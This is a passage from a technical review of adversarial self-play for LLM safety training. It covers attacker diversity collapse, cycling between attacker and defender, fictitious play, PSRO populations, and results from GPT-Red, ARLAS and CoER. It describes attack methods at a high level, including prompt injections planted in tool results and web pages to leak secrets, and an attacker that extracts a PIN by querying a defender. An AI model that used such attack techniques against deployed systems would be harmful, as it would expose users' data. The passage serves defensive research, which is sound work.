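To reward new tactics rather than new topics, Beutel and colleagues identified the directions in the embeddings that correspond to the goals and removed them before measuring similarity. The remainder roughly represents style. They tested this method and a "curiosity" reward, proposed by Hong and colleagues in 2024, on jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. The curiosity reward penalizes attacks that resemble those in earlier batches.

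| Training | Diversity | Style diversity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with one example in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Specific goals and similarity to an example | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, with novelty over several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with novelty measured on style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

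Rewarding the attacker only for success removed nearly all variety from its attacks. The full method recovered a good part of that variety, but its attacks succeeded less often. The curiosity reward recovered less, and its success rate was erratic, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points over three runs. These results come from the developers of a competing method, so they may not show the curiosity reward at its best.

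The diversity scores can also overstate how varied an attacker's output is. Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their higher scores. Their own attackers often ignored the specific goals and wrote whatever would trigger the general harm classifier. On the tests for the specific goals, the version without the novelty reward succeeded 15% of the time, and the versions with it succeeded 3% of the time. Some of the added variety therefore came from attacks that did not pursue the assigned goal.

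Another approach trains the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximize reward. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) does this with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. If the novel earned 0.6 and the debugging story 0.5, an attacker that maximized reward would always write novels, but a proportional one choosing between the two would write them about 55% of the time. Raising both rewards to the fifth power would increase the novel's share to 71%. Because training is sensitive to how sharply the rewards differ, the method adds a second stage, which fine-tunes the original model on the high-reward prompts from the first. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) instead starts with supervised fine-tuning, to teach the attacker what a successful attack looks like.

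GFlowNets can collapse too. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, attribute this to unstable training, which red-teaming's noisy rewards make worse. Part of the difficulty is that turning rewards into probabilities requires dividing by the total reward of all possible prompts, which the network can only estimate. The paper's method instead compares prompts in pairs. A prompt that earns twice the reward of another should be twice as probable, whatever the total is. The method also filters noisy rewards and discourages gibberish, and the paper reports more varied and more successful attacks than with earlier methods.

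Hu and colleagues train their attacker with DPO on its own successful and unsuccessful prompts. To keep the attacks varied, they repeatedly find the most similar pair of training examples and delete one. This reduces the most common trick's share of the data, so the attacker learns more from rarer tricks. They recommend prioritizing variety when the attacks will be used to safety-train a defender, and success when the aim is to find as many risks as possible.

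It is less clear how these methods would work in co-training. Beutel and colleagues kept their target fixed, so they needed the novelty reward to make the attacker abandon a trick that still worked. A defender that learns to resist old tricks would already give the attacker some reason to change tactics, and a novelty reward might then push it away from weaknesses before the defender had fully fixed them. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding strategies that differ from those in recent attacks, or giving the attacker several sets of instructions, but they tested neither. They also suggest training against a varied pool of defenders, which Wallace and colleagues found prevented collapse in GPT-Red.

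## Whether training goes in circles

An attacker that keeps changing its tactics may not make the defender safer, because the two players could be going in circles, with the defender losing an old defence each time it learns a new one. In some simple games, this cycle never ends. Experiments with language models mostly point to real progress, but this has been tested more thoroughly for attackers than for defenders.

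### The smallest cycle

Suppose the attacker can use only the novel and the debugging story from the running example, and the defender must choose between two defences that each stop one attack. The table gives the attack success rates.

| | Defence against novels | Defence against debugging stories |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 0% | 100% |
| Debugging story | 100% | 0% |

If the attacker writes novels, the defender's best reply is the defence against novels. The attacker's best reply is then to switch to debugging stories. The defender switches its defence, the attacker goes back to novels, and the defender switches back, so after four moves both players are where they started. No fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium, because whoever is losing can gain by switching. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds, in which case half of the attacks succeed.

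Neural networks change gradually instead of jumping to the best reply. Let the attacker write novels with probability ½ + x, and let the defender use the defence against novels with probability ½ + y. The attack success rate is then

(½ + x)(½ − y) + (½ − x)(½ + y) = ½ − 2xy

The attacker therefore tries to make xy small and the defender tries to make it large, and the equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players take a gradient step on xy at the same moment, with learning rate η, their new positions are

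x_new = x − ηy

y_new = y + ηx

Squaring and adding these gives

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step and by 64% over 100 steps. The players also circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, so they spiral outwards until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

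Small changes to the procedure alter this result. If the players take turns, so that the defender's step uses the attacker's new position, x² + y² − ηxy stays constant and the players circle the equilibrium for ever at roughly the same distance. A penalty on each player of β/2 times the square of its own coordinate can draw them inwards. With β = 0.1, simultaneous steps then shrink the distance by about 39% over 100 steps. The penalties for drift in real co-training are similar, but they pull each model towards its starting point, which is not usually the equilibrium.

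### Why a defender that reads the prompt need not cycle

The defender in this game has to choose its defence before it knows which attack is coming, but a language model reads the prompt before it responds, as in the game that Wen and colleagues define. One model can therefore learn to refuse the harmful request whether it is presented as a novel or as a debugging story. This option adds a column of zeros to the table. Once the defender has learned both defences, neither player can gain by switching, so the cycle ends.

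The adversarial forgetting that Yu and colleagues describe could restart the cycle if learning to handle requests disguised as debugging stories weakened the defender's older defence against those disguised as novels. Self-RedTeam only partly protects against this. The seeds that skip the attacker keep the defender practising on plain harmful requests, but the defender sees disguised requests only in the styles that the current attacker uses.

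Limited capacity would have a similar effect. A defender that could guard against only two of three tricks at a time would always be open to the third. Models with billions of weights can presumably handle three tricks, but there may be very many ways to disguise a request.

The cycle can also return without any forgetting if the defender has to refuse harmless requests to stop attacks. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker also wins when the defender refuses a harmless prompt. Suppose the defender can judge a disguised prompt only by its style. If it refuses prompts written as novels and answers those written as debugging questions, the attacker does best to rewrite harmful seeds as debugging questions and harmless seeds as novels. The defender should then answer novels and refuse debugging questions, after which the attacker should swap the styles again.

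Seeing the prompt does not help the defender here, because the same style signals a harmful request at one point in training and a harmless one at another. The attacker could also split both harmful and harmless seeds evenly between the two styles. If Self-RedTeam's rewards were weighted equally, the defender could then do no better than refuse or evade every disguised request. That would end the cycle but make the defender useless for harmless requests in either style. The defender can avoid both problems by recognising the underlying request, whatever its style.

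### Ranked and cyclic parts of a game

Most games lie somewhere between a clear ranking and a pure cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2019 how to split a symmetric zero-sum game into two such parts. In the ranked part, each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings determines the result. In the cyclic part, each player's gains against some opponents cancel its losses against others. The same idea gives a formula for the success rate of attacker i against defender j:

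S(i, j) = m + a_i − d_j + c(i, j)

Here m is the average success rate over all pairs, a_i is how far attacker i exceeds that average, and d_j is how far defender j lowers it. The remainder, c(i, j), averages zero across defenders for each attacker and across attackers for each defender. In the smallest cycle, m is 50%, every a_i and d_j is zero, and c is either +50 or −50 percentage points.

A cyclic part does not necessarily make training cycle. The two games below differ only in how well the debugging story works.

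| Game | Attack | Success against defender 1 | Success against defender 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ranked | Novel | 90% | 10% |
| Mostly ranked | Debugging story | 70% | 30% |
| Mostly cyclic | Novel | 90% | 10% |
| Mostly cyclic | Debugging story | 30% | 70% |

In the mostly ranked game, the defenders' ratings shift the success rate by 30 points either way, while the cyclic part shifts it by only 10. Defender 2 is better against both attacks, so the developer can choose it and stop. In the mostly cyclic game, the ratings shift the success rate by 10 points and the cyclic part shifts it by 30. Defender 2 is still better on average, but it is worse against debugging stories, so the best replies cycle as before. In a game of this size, they cycle only if the cyclic part is larger than the rating differences on both sides.

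In 2020, Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that many real games are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents the strength of a strategy and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards the strongest strategies. If safety training had this shape, the attacker and defender might cycle for a while at middling strength, but they would have less room to do so as they improved.

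*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* claims to find this shape in red-teaming. The researchers used the Gamified Red Teaming Solver (GRTS) to train growing populations of 3-billion-parameter attackers and defenders. A separate model set the players' payoffs by scoring how toxic the defender's replies were. The variance of the payoffs first rose and then fell, which the paper interprets as the top widening and narrowing. It concludes that populations are necessary to get past the cyclic region.

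However, the spread of the payoffs does not measure cycling, because perfectly ranked players can produce the same spread as a purely cyclic game. Suppose a strong attacker succeeds 90% of the time against a weak defender and 50% against a strong one, while a weak attacker succeeds 50% and 10% of the time. These players are perfectly ranked, and the four rates have a standard deviation of about 28 points. The standard deviation is the same in a purely cyclic game where one attacker succeeds 78% of the time against the first defender and 22% against the second, and the other attacker has the opposite results. The observed rise and fall in the spread could therefore mean only that some models improved before others caught up. Separating the payoffs into ranked and cyclic parts at each stage would test for cycling more directly.

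The paper's measurements of exploitability are more informative. Exploitability is the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to its best reply while the other kept the same strategy. It is zero at an equilibrium, but in the smallest cycle it stays high however often the players switch. With GRTS, it fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations, in units of the toxicity score. This is good evidence that the populations moved towards an equilibrium, although any search that misses the best reply will underestimate exploitability. The fall does not show whether the game had a large cyclic part.

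### Testing every attacker against every defender

To test directly for cycling, researchers could save both players at regular intervals and run every saved attacker against every saved defender on the same seeds. The tables show three possible results for checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of training. In all three, the attacker succeeds 60% of the time against the defender saved at the same time, so an ordinary training curve would look the same in each case.

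If both players make steady progress, success rises down each column and falls along each row:

| Steady progress | Early defender | Middle defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Middle attacker | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Final attacker | 90% | 80% | 60% |

If both players cycle, the final pair behaves just like the early one:

| Cycling | Early defender | Middle defender | Final defender |
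|---|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Middle attacker | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Final attacker | 60% | 10% | 60% |

The attacker might also improve while the defender forgets:

| Forgetful defender | Early defender | Middle defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Middle attacker | 75% | 60% | 55% |
| Final attacker | 90% | 75% | 60% |

Here, each attacker does better than the one before against every defender, and the final attacker does worse against each successive defender. The problem is visible only in the top row, where the middle defender nearly stops the early attacker but the final defender fails against it half the time. This would matter after release, because real attackers can still use old attacks. The remainder c in the formula for S(i, j) also distinguishes the three cases. Its largest value is about 8 points with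 steady progress, 19 with a forgetful defender and 44 with cycling.

The early attacker should write new attacks for this test, because a defender may still refuse the exact prompts it trained on after losing the more general defence. A judge not used in training should grade the replies, and the test should include a matching set of harmless requests to check for over-refusal. Some apparent forgetting might be desirable. If the middle defender stopped the early attacker by refusing all requests for fiction, a later defender that answered harmless ones again might let a few old attacks through.

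The test takes fairly little compute if the attackers do not query the defender. With ten checkpoints of each player and 320 seeds, it requires 3,200 attacks and 32,000 replies, with no further training. At success rates near 50%, the difference between two entries would have a standard error of about four points, so a rise from 10% to 50% would be clear, but a fall from 60% to 55% could be chance.

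### What GPT-Red's checkpoints show

Wallace and colleagues tracked self-play on IH-Challenge, a set of tasks in which the attacker tries to make the defender break an instruction from its developer. The attacker started as an internal OpenAI model trained to be helpful without refusing, and the defender as a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to stop one strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another.

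Wallace and colleagues call these dynamics healthy, but the smallest cycle would produce the same dips and recoveries. The difference is whether the attacker's next strategy is new. In the attacks the researchers examined, simple attempts to override the system message appeared early in training, while more complex attacks, such as planted text that imitates the defender's reasoning, appeared only later. This suggests progress, although the evidence is qualitative. It also does not show that the simple attacks had stopped working, because the attacker could have abandoned them only because other attacks worked better.

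The researchers also tested attacker checkpoints against earlier and later defender checkpoints to see whether the attacker was forgetting old skills. They report that later attackers were "nearly monotonically better at breaking all defender checkpoints". Attackers trained against a fixed defender were strong mainly against that defender.

This result is hard to explain if the attacker was cycling. In the cycling table, the middle attacker does much worse than the early one against the early defender, and the final attacker does much worse than the middle one against the middle defender. But the attacker may have improved partly by learning to search. If it could test drafts on the defender here, as it does in training, it would not have needed to know in advance which attack would work. In the smallest cycle, for example, an attacker that could test both the novel and the debugging story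 would beat either defence.

The comparison also doesn't show whether later defenders still stop earlier attackers. Better attackers are consistent with both the table with the forgetful defender and the one with steady progress. One could answer the question from the same grid of results by following each early attacker across successive defenders, but Wallace and colleagues discuss only the attackers. They describe the early checkpoints as poor attackers, but a low success rate against the final defender would be little evidence of progress if those attackers had also done badly against the first one. The informative cases would be attackers that often succeeded until a later defender learned to stop them.

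The defender's average robustness on held-out direct prompt injections, measured separately, rose almost steadily during self-play. It rose faster and ended higher than when the defender trained against a fixed attacker, with or without the tool for testing drafts. If the defender had kept losing old defences, its score on a fixed test should have dropped from time to time, so large-scale forgetting seems unlikely. But an average can hide smaller losses. If a defender lost 20 points on one of six tests and gained 10 on each of the others, its average would still rise by 5 points.

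### Two other grids of checkpoints

Wen and colleagues also compared attackers and defenders from different stages of training with their method, MAGIC, using 320 HarmBench requests as seeds. The attacker improved early on while the defender adapted quickly, and the attacker then found it increasingly hard to improve its attacks. They conclude that the game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium.

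Stable results are evidence against continued cycling, but they do not show that the players have reached an equilibrium. Results may also stabilize because the attacker has narrowed to a few tactics, even if other attacks would work. To test for an equilibrium, one could freeze the final defender and train a new attacker against it from a different starting point. If the new attacker succeeded much more often than the old one, the original players had stopped improving without reaching an equilibrium. One would also need to freeze the final attacker and train a new defender against it.

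GRTS comes closest to answering the question about old attackers. It compared attackers and defenders from different iterations in three-round conversations. The table gives approximate attack success rates for the start and end of training.

| | Untrained defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 40% | Almost 0% |
| Final attacker | 70% | 10% |

This is the pattern of steady progress, including in the top row, where the final defender stops the original attacker almost completely. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* also reports that, across its wider grid, attacks succeeded more often with later attackers and less often against later defenders. However, GRTS deliberately keeps earlier opponents in training, so its results do not show what happens if each player faces only the latest opponent. The toxicity model that graded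 these conversations also supplied the training reward, so the low rates may partly reflect its errors.

### Self-RedTeam's training curves

In Self-RedTeam, each player always faces the current version of the other. Liu and colleagues report that the defender did poorly at first but improved steadily, while the attacker's success declined. These results correspond to the diagonal of the grid, where each attacker meets the defender saved at the same point in training.

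The decline is evidence against the smallest cycle in its pure form, because an attacker that could always return to a working trick would recover its success. However, the curves might not show a slower or weaker cycle, because they average three runs and averaging can hide waves that peak at different times. Three equal waves, each a third of a cycle apart, average to a flat line. The differences between runs would still widen the confidence bands that Liu and colleagues include in their plots.

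The runs were also short. Liu and colleagues planned the learning rate over 300 steps but stopped training at 200. In the gradient example, a full circle takes about 63 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 628 at 0.01, so someone who watched only the first 100 steps at the lower rate might mistake part of a circle for steady progress. The learning rates in that example are not comparable to those used to train language models, and nobody knows how long a cycle between language models would take.

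The learning rate in Self-RedTeam also fell during training, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ towards 5 × 10⁻⁸. On a standard cosine schedule, it would be about a third of its starting value by step 200. Smaller updates flatten the curves whether or not the players are near an equilibrium.

A good training curve does not guarantee a good defender. The defender that Liu and colleagues trained only on stored attacks quickly reached an almost perfect rate of harmless replies in training, and it decided better than the self-play defender when to refuse. Yet it was less robust to WildJailbreak's disguised requests. This weakness did not show in its training curve, which measured success only against a fixed set of attacks.

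Fixed benchmarks are more useful for detecting forgetting, because the test stays the same while the defender changes. Liu and colleagues evaluated eight checkpoints per training method on five benchmarks, using the version of Llama with its refusals removed. When both methods included supervised examples, scores varied less across checkpoints after self-play than after training only the defender, and the self-play models were also safer. If self-play had kept replacing one defence with another, its scores should have varied more. However, the benchmarks do not include the attacks from earlier in each run, so a defender could keep a steady score while becoming vulnerable again to an attack that its own attacker had stopped using.

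## Training against many opponents at once

A defender loses no reward for forgetting an old defence if its current opponent never uses the attack it stops. Training against a mixture of old and new opponents penalises this forgetting. If a defender practises half the time against an old attacker that writes novels and half against a new one that writes debugging stories, stopping only the debugging stories means failing half the time, so it earns more reward by learning to stop both.

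A mixture of defenders can also keep the attacker from narrowing its range of attacks, if they have different weaknesses and the attacker can tell them apart. If the novel works on three of five defenders, the debugging story works on the other two, and nothing else works, an attacker that doesn't know which defender it faces does best to write novels every time, and it succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker that can test its drafts first can succeed every time, but only by using both tricks.

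### Fictitious play

The oldest method of this kind is fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves, not only the latest. The table shows this method on the smallest cycle, in which each of two defences stops one of two attacks. Both players start with novels, and a player with two equally good replies repeats its last choice.

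| Round | Attack | Defence against | Attacks so far (novels, debugging stories) | Defences so far (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novel | Novels | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | Debugging story | Novels | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 3 | Debugging story | Novels | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |
| 4 | Debugging story | Debugging stories | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| 5 | Debugging story | Debugging stories | 1, 4 | 3, 2 |
| 6 | Debugging story | Debugging stories | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |
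| 7 | Debugging story | Debugging stories | 1, 6 | 3, 4 |
| 8 | Novel | Debugging stories | 2, 6 | 3, 5 |

The defender switches only in round 4, once the record holds more debugging stories than novels. The attacker returns to novels in round 8 for a similar reason. The players keep switching, and each cycle takes longer than the one before, but the record slowly evens out. After 100 rounds it contains 45 novels and 55 debugging stories, and after 10,000 rounds each share is within about one percentage point of the equilibrium of one half.

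However, only the record approaches the equilibrium. The latest defender still stops just one of the two attacks, so a developer would gain nothing by releasing it. The developer could instead release a random mix of saved defenders or, more practically, train one defender against the mixed record. A language model that can learn both defences would leave the cycle in round 3, because by then the record contains both attacks and the general defence is the best reply to it.

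### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play assumes that each player can look up its best reply in a table. Nobody can list every strategy of a language model, so the reply has to come from training. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues described a general method for this, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). A policy is a trained player, and an oracle is any procedure that finds a good reply, such as a reinforcement-learning run.

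PSRO keeps a population of players on each side. It plays every attacker against every defender, records the results in a table, and uses the table to compute how often each player should appear at equilibrium. It then trains a new attacker against this mix of defenders and a new defender against the mix of attackers, adds them to the populations, and fills in the larger table. The process stops when neither new player does better than its side's current mix.

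Suppose there are three attacks (novels, debugging stories and code words), and a defender can guard against any two of them. The populations start with one attacker that writes novels and one defender that guards against the other two.

| Round | Attackers | Attacks that each defender stops | Success rate at the table's equilibrium | New player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novel | Debugging + code words | 100% | Defender: novels + debugging |
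| 2 | Novel | The above, and novels + debugging | 0% | Attacker: code words |
| 3 | Novel, code words | The same two | 50% | Defender: novels + code words |
| 4 | Novel, code words | All three pairs | 0% | Attacker: debugging |
| 5 | All three | All three pairs | 33% | None |

In round 3, the table again shows the smallest cycle, and the equilibrium uses each attacker and each defender half the time. A defender trained against only the latest attacker could learn to stop code words but no longer stop novels, while one trained against the mix has to stop both. In round 5, the equilibrium uses each player a third of the time, and no player can improve.

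The success rate is 0% in rounds 2 and 4, long before the defenders are as safe as they can be. A perfect score against the whole population of attackers is therefore weak evidence of safety unless somebody has searched hard for a new attacker. With language models, that search is never complete, so an oracle can miss a good attack and stop too early, and the table won't show this.

PSRO includes simpler methods as special cases. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives ordinary co-training, and weighting all past opponents equally gives a form of fictitious play. The full method takes more compute. Twenty attackers and twenty defenders make 400 pairs, so testing each pair on 320 seeds takes 128,000 exchanges, and every new player needs its own training run.

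### AlphaStar's league

The best-known application is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019. It reached Grandmaster level, the highest rank, at StarCraft II, a strategy game where strategies often form cycles in which each beats the next. AlphaStar trained in a league, a growing collection of current players and frozen copies of earlier ones.

The main agents, the players that DeepMind wanted to make strong, spent about a third of their games on ordinary self-play. Most of the rest were against past players, with more games against those that the agent tended to lose to. One of the weighting rules was

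weight of an opponent = (1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent. With p = 2, past opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time get about 1%, 23% and 76% of the games. An old opponent that the agent starts losing to again automatically gets more games, which is a direct remedy for forgetting.

The league also included exploiters, which were trained only to find weaknesses in other agents. Some played against the current main agents and others against the whole league. A single trick that beat a main agent was enough to give that agent useful practice, so an exploiter didn't have to be a good all-round player. Once an exploiter had succeeded or run out of time, the league could save a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting weights.

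In safety training, the defender corresponds to the main agent and the attacker to an exploiter. Resetting the attacker from time to time might help against diversity collapse, because the new attacker would not start out favouring the attack the old one used most. But it would have to relearn how to attack, which takes compute.

### Populations of language models

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* introduced populations of models to red-teaming in 2023. To show the problem with a fixed defender, the paper cites an attacker that asked about stealing in 54.7% of its questions and about killing in 23.1%. Its method, GRTS, divides a conversation into two levels. At the lower level, a model learns to choose the tokens of a single message. At the upper level, each message is a move in a multi-turn game between attacker and defender.

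GRTS keeps its populations at the upper level, where it uses equilibrium solvers and fictitious play to decide how to combine the saved players and repeatedly reduces what an opponent could gain against the combination. It also measures the diversity of the attacks to keep the attackers from all using one kind. The paper treats each attacker as a stand-in for a human red-teamer with a particular background. As in fictitious play, the convergence guarantee of GRTS applies to the combination of players, not to any single defender.

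*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler population against indirect prompt injection. In its method, ARLAS, the defender carries out tasks on simulated web pages while holding invented private details, such as a password. At each step, the attacker adds text to the page meant to make the defender leak them. A leak gives the attacker +1 and the defender −1, and completing the task without a leak reverses these rewards. If neither happens, both get −1, so the game isn't quite zero-sum, although the paper calls it that.

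In ARLAS, both models first imitate successful episodes from larger models, because untrained models rarely succeed at attacking or defending. Reinforcement learning then runs for 15 iterations. In each defender training episode, ARLAS draws the opponent uniformly at random from all the attackers saved so far. The attacker trains against only the latest defender. Wang and colleagues chose this asymmetry so that the attacker would look for new attacks instead of repeating ones that work only on outdated defenders.

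They also tested attackers and defenders from different stages against each other on unseen tasks. The table gives the share of episodes in which the defender leaked information, with Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in both roles.

| Attacker | Defender after imitation | After 5 iterations | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 22% | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| After 5 iterations | 30% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
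| After 10 iterations | 45% | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| After 15 iterations | 53% | 45% | 42% | 37% |

The values in each row never rise from left to right, so the later defenders hadn't lost their resistance to the earlier attackers. GPT-Red's published comparison of checkpoints leaves out this evidence on forgetting. The diagonal rises from 22% to 37% because the attacker improved faster than the defender. From the training curve alone, the defender would have seemed to be getting worse.

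To find out how much of this came from the population, Wang and colleagues trained another pair in which the defender met only the latest attacker. They then tested the final defenders against four attackers. One came from a version of SPAG that they had adapted to web tasks. SPAG is an earlier method for training language models through adversarial word games.

| Attacker | Defender trained on the latest attacker | Defender trained on all past attackers |
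|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | 3% |
| SPAG | 6% | 6% |
| Trained without the population | 10% | 6% |
| Trained with the population | 41% | 34% |
| Average | 15% | 12% |

Most of the difference in the average comes from the last attacker, which only the second defender had trained with. The row above it is more convincing, because there the defender trained on the population did better than the defender that had actually trained with that attacker.

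The attackers differed more than the defenders did. The attacker trained alongside the population-trained defender broke the original model 55% of the time, compared with 11% for the other attacker. Both attackers had trained only against the latest defender, so the first attacker's advantage presumably came from facing a defender that kept its old defences, which forced the attacker to find new attacks.

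On AgentDojo, a separate test of agents, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against the defender trained on the population, compared with 6.6% against the defender trained without it and 6.3% against the original model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the population is critical for robustness. But SPAG, which used a different learning algorithm, also reached 5.4% without a population, so a population may be one of several ways to get this improvement.

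The attacks also became more varied during training, but Wang and colleagues measured variety over all the attacks written up to each point. This measure can rise even if each attacker writes a narrow range of attacks, as long as that range differs from one attacker to the next. That would still help the defender, because it trains against all the attackers.

### Old opponents for both players

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker, as well as the defender, against old opponents that no longer learn. Both players start from Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker can inject text several times during one task, adjusting each attempt to what the defender has done so far. Of the episodes with an attack, 40% pair the two current models, 25% pair the current defender with an old attacker, and 25% pair the current attacker with an old defender. The other 10% use pre-written attacks.

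Zhang and colleagues trained four versions that differ in which models face old opponents. The defender columns cover 1,187 test cases. The last column gives each attacker's success rate against the original model, counting only episodes in which the attacker had a chance to inject text.

| Old opponents for | Attack success rate against the defender | Tasks completed safely | Attacker's success against the original model |
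|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 28.5% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| The defender only | 28.0% | 52.2% | 58.2% |
| The attacker only | 27.6% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Both players | 26.4% | 54.1% | 65.7% |

Every change is in the expected direction, but the defender's are small. The best and worst defenders differ by 25 cases out of 1,187, and each row comes from a single training run, so chance variation between runs could explain much of the gap. The attacker gained about eight points, mostly from training against old defenders. This fits the argument that varied defenders help an attacker, and it suggests that ARLAS may produce a weaker attacker by training it against only the latest defender.

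The saved attackers were more useful afterwards, as a way to generate training data. Zhang and colleagues had them attack two stronger models, then fine-tuned the defender on the episodes in which those models finished the task safely. The success rate of attacks on the defender fell from about 26% to 0.2%. To separate the effect of the saved attackers from that of the stronger models, the researchers compared these examples with ones collected from the same two models under fixed attacks.

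| Defender before fine-tuning | Examples under fixed attacks | Examples under saved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Co-trained model | 9.0% | 0.25% |

The population improved the examples and co-training improved the starting point, but neither accounts for all of the improvement, because even the original model improved greatly when it learned from stronger models under fixed attacks. One try by one attacker also missed most of the cases that a small population could break. It broke the final defender in 0.25% of cases, but when Zhang and colleagues used four saved attackers with two tries each, at least one attack succeeded in 4.97%.

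The methods of Liu and colleagues, Wen and colleagues and *AgentSafeEvo* do without old opponents.

### GPT-Red's training loop

GPT-Red is the largest published use of several opponents in safety training. Wallace and colleagues start with an attacker and defenders that can already reason at length, and each iteration has seven steps:

1. Sample a task, made up of a conversation and a set of files, and choose one of the defenders.
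2. Choose where the attack will go, usually the result of a tool call, and give the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. Also give it some information about the task, such as the user's last message.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender until it submits a final attack, and discard the test exchanges.
4. Check that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
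5. Insert the attack into the defender's work and let the defender continue from there.
6. Compute the rewards for that task.
7. Update the attacker and the defender by reinforcement learning.

The rewards are usually asymmetric. The attacker earns reward for achieving its goal, and the defender for completing the user's task despite the attack. If the defender ignores a planted instruction but does the task badly, both models fail.

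In step 3, the attacker has a terminal and a tool for querying the defender. It writes a draft to a file and submits it to the tool, which runs the defender on the draft. Depending on the task, the tool returns the defender's full transcript, feedback from judges and the probabilities the defender assigned to its tokens. The attacker can then edit the draft or write a program that generates many variants. In one example, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the remaining possibilities into groups and using the defender's answers to rule groups out. Few outsiders could see token probabilities, so the defender practises against an attacker with more information than most real ones have.

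To test the value of these queries, Wallace and colleagues had an untrained attacker either make independent attempts or see the result of each attempt before writing the next, with the same number of tries in both cases. The attacker succeeded more often when it saw the results, especially when it had many tries. The tool also matters for diversity because it lets the attacker find the current defender's weaknesses, like the attacker in the example with five defenders.

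#### Ordinary tasks as training environments

Wallace and colleagues reuse tasks OpenAI already had for teaching its models to browse, write code and use tools, rather than writing attack scenarios by hand. They pause the defender partway through a task and let the attacker edit something an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email or one search result. The original task still determines whether the defender succeeded. Every new kind of task OpenAI adds to its ordinary training can be reused in the same way.

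The environments cover web browsing, email and calendar services, general tool use and programming. In some, the attacker must put its instructions in an image, such as an advertisement on a page that the defender sees as a screenshot. For direct injections, the developer's message sets a rule that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker writes a less privileged message. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker has had less training on jailbreaks, images and long conversations than on the other tasks.

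For the final run, the attacker started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained on all of these environments. Wallace and colleagues mixed in ordinary training tasks to keep it honest and good at following instructions.

The paper is unclear about whether the defenders were also training during this run. Its abstract describes a varied population of defenders trained alongside the attacker, but its account of the final run mentions "a suite of past defender models", up to and including GPT-5.5. If those past models stayed frozen, the run trained one attacker against many fixed targets, which is closer to how AlphaStar trained its exploiters than to full co-training.

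Over a longer period, OpenAI's process does resemble PSRO. Since GPT-5.2, each new production model has trained on attacks from an earlier version of GPT-Red, and the finished models have become opponents for the next attacker. Each round of this outer loop lasts as long as the gap between releases, and the latest defender is GPT-5.6.

#### What several defenders changed

In preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker collapse when it trained against a single defender, but they give no figures for how often this happened or how narrow the attacks became. They also say that attackers trained without a learning defender were more likely to collapse, but they mark this experiment "not shown".

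The paper plots the results of a third experiment, in which Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses instead of relying on one attack that worked on all of them.

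Since the defenders were frozen, this result suggests that variety among opponents can help even when none of them learns. But an attacker that revises its wording until a model complies may produce nine versions of the same tactic, each tuned to a different defender, and these could also fail to transfer. Sorting the attacks by tactic, as Liu and colleagues did for Self-RedTeam, would show whether they differ in more than wording. Comparing this attacker with one that used the same compute on a single defender would show how much of the variety came from having nine.

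### Which opponents to keep

Giving every past opponent equal weight is simple, but it leaves less practice against the newest one as the pool grows. By the last of ARLAS's 15 iterations, the defender faces the newest and strongest attacker in only one of every 15 episodes. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by reserving 40% of the episodes that include an attack for the current attacker and defender.

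Equal weights also add noise. ARLAS compares the reward for each of the defender's episodes with the average for the same task, but episodes on one task can involve different attackers. An episode against a weak early attacker may earn an above-average reward however the defender behaved, so training can reinforce behaviour that only looked good because the attacker was weak.

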